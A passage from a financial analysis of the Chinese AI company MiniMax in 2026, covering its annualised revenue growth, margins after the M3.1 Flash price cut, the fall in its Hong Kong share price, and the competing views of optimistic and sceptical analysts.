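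M2.7 can't have contributed much directly to the summer's growth. ARR was around $300 million or somewhat higher when M3 replaced M2.7 at the start of June, so well over half of the August total came after that. Many M2.7 users presumably switched to M3 and kept spending, but MiniMax publishes nothing that shows how many.

MiniMax released H3's weights in early August and reported more than 24 million downloads in about three weeks. Downloads earn no revenue by themselves, but Caijing reports that use of MiniMax's own H3 service also grew quickly, so H3 may have added to August's ARR, particularly from consumers. It came too late to explain July's token use, which fits better with M3 and with agents that send many requests for each task.

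### What $800 million implies for the year

Analysts forecast that MiniMax would bring in about $364 million in revenue in 2026. It brought in 32% of that in the first half, so to meet the forecast it needs another $247 million in the second half, an average of $41 million a month.

A steady ARR of $800 million works out to $66.7 million a month. At that rate, September to December would produce $267 million, enough to beat the forecast without counting July and August. If those two months brought in $25 million each, the second quarter's monthly average, the year's total would be about $433 million. If ARR were $800 million from July through December, the total would be $517 million.

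The forecast would be right only if ARR dropped to about $590 million from September onwards. A fall that large is possible in a business with few long commitments, but the August figures show no sign of one. The forecast may have been out of date.

Wei reports that management was confident of reaching $1 billion by the end of the year. That requires growth of only 25% in four months, a slower pace than the summer's. The company may have chosen a target it was sure to meet, or it may have expected lower prices to hold revenue back.

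MiniMax does not seem to have published an ARR figure since August, and its next full accounts are not due until 2027. It cut prices again on 19 October by releasing M3.1 Flash, which costs users 70% less and runs nearly three times as fast, according to 金融界's *MiniMax M3.1 Flash上线，性能全面加强* (2026). At that price, customers would have to use 3.3 times as much for MiniMax to earn the same revenue.

Yan Junjie had set a target for M3.1 of cutting the cost of running the model to about a third of M3's at launch. Nobody outside MiniMax knows M3's actual margin, but if M3 cost 82 cents per dollar of sales, M3.1 would cost about 27 cents for the same usage. A 70% price cut would reduce the revenue from that usage to 30 cents, leaving a margin of about 9%. Customers would save 70 cents and MiniMax would save 55, so the price cut would be larger than the cost saving.

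### The fall in the share price

MiniMax's shares lost most of their value while its revenue was multiplying:

| Date in 2026 | Price | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| 18 March | HK$1,330 (high) | MiniMax released M2.7 that day |
| 29 May | HK$840 | It had announced the doubling of ARR the day before |
| 8 June | HK$508 | M3 had been out for a week |
| 9 July | HK$297.40 | Early investors became free to sell |
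| 20 July | HK$193.10 | Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3 |
| 27 August | HK$314 | MiniMax had published its half-year results |
| 20 October | HK$168.30 (low) | M3.1 Flash had come out the evening before |

MiniMax's value fell by more than half, from the $33.7 billion reported in May to about $14.0 billion on 27 August. The share price did not fall because of a split, which would have made each share a smaller part of the company. MiniMax had 313.6 million shares at the end of June, which at HK$840 each gives the May valuation. The only later change was the July sale, which brought the total to 349.2 million.

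The October price was the lowest since the listing, according to 财新网's *MiniMax沉寂4个多月后再发新文本模型* (2026), and 2% above the HK$165 that the first investors paid. It was also 87% below the March high. That matches the fall reported in 金融界's *MiniMax发布新一代Flash模型* (2026), so the shares were not split in the autumn either.

The spring prices were a poor measure of the company's worth. Only about 5% of the shares were available to trade, according to 虎嗅网's June article *腰斩的MiniMax，何时见底？* (2026), and another 46% were due to become available in July. When they did, the price fell by nearly 18% in a day. The next morning MiniMax announced a sale of new shares at a further discount of about 10%, according to its *根据一般授权配售35,600,000新A类股份* (2026). Its rival Zhipu did much better over this period, according to Hsiao's *MiniMax bets US$2 billion on AI infrastructure* (2026), so the selling was not just a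 retreat from Chinese AI companies.

### Optimists and sceptics

In Wei's optimistic reading, revenue is growing faster than research spending, so losses should peak within a few quarters, and the low margin should recover as newer models become cheaper to run. Citi thought M3.1 Flash strengthened MiniMax's position and could speed up its income from businesses. Goldman Sachs had a price target of HK$860 in August.

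Wei's argument holds for growth rates, but MiniMax still spends more on research than it earns in revenue. If both kept growing at the first half's rates, revenue would overtake research spending in the first half of 2028, at about $1.7 billion each. But MiniMax has to fund research from gross profit, which would be only about $306 million at a margin of 17.9%. The case for MiniMax therefore depends on a much higher margin, and its latest price cut makes that harder to reach.

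奇点湃 is sceptical because customers have not shown that they will pay more for a better model. M3 went on sale at twice M2.7's price, but MiniMax cut it to M2.7's level within about two weeks. JPMorgan then downgraded the shares, and its price target in August was HK$260. Citi, which later praised M3.1 Flash, expected an adjusted loss of about $710 million for 2026, which implies a loss of $417 million in the second half.

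The sceptics have the stronger case on profit. Even with revenue of $800 million a year, a margin of 17.9% would yield $143 million, while research spending at the first half's rate would be $594 million a year. The optimists have been right about demand so far. Customers were spending far more in August than in May, and they were spending it on a newer model than M2.7.
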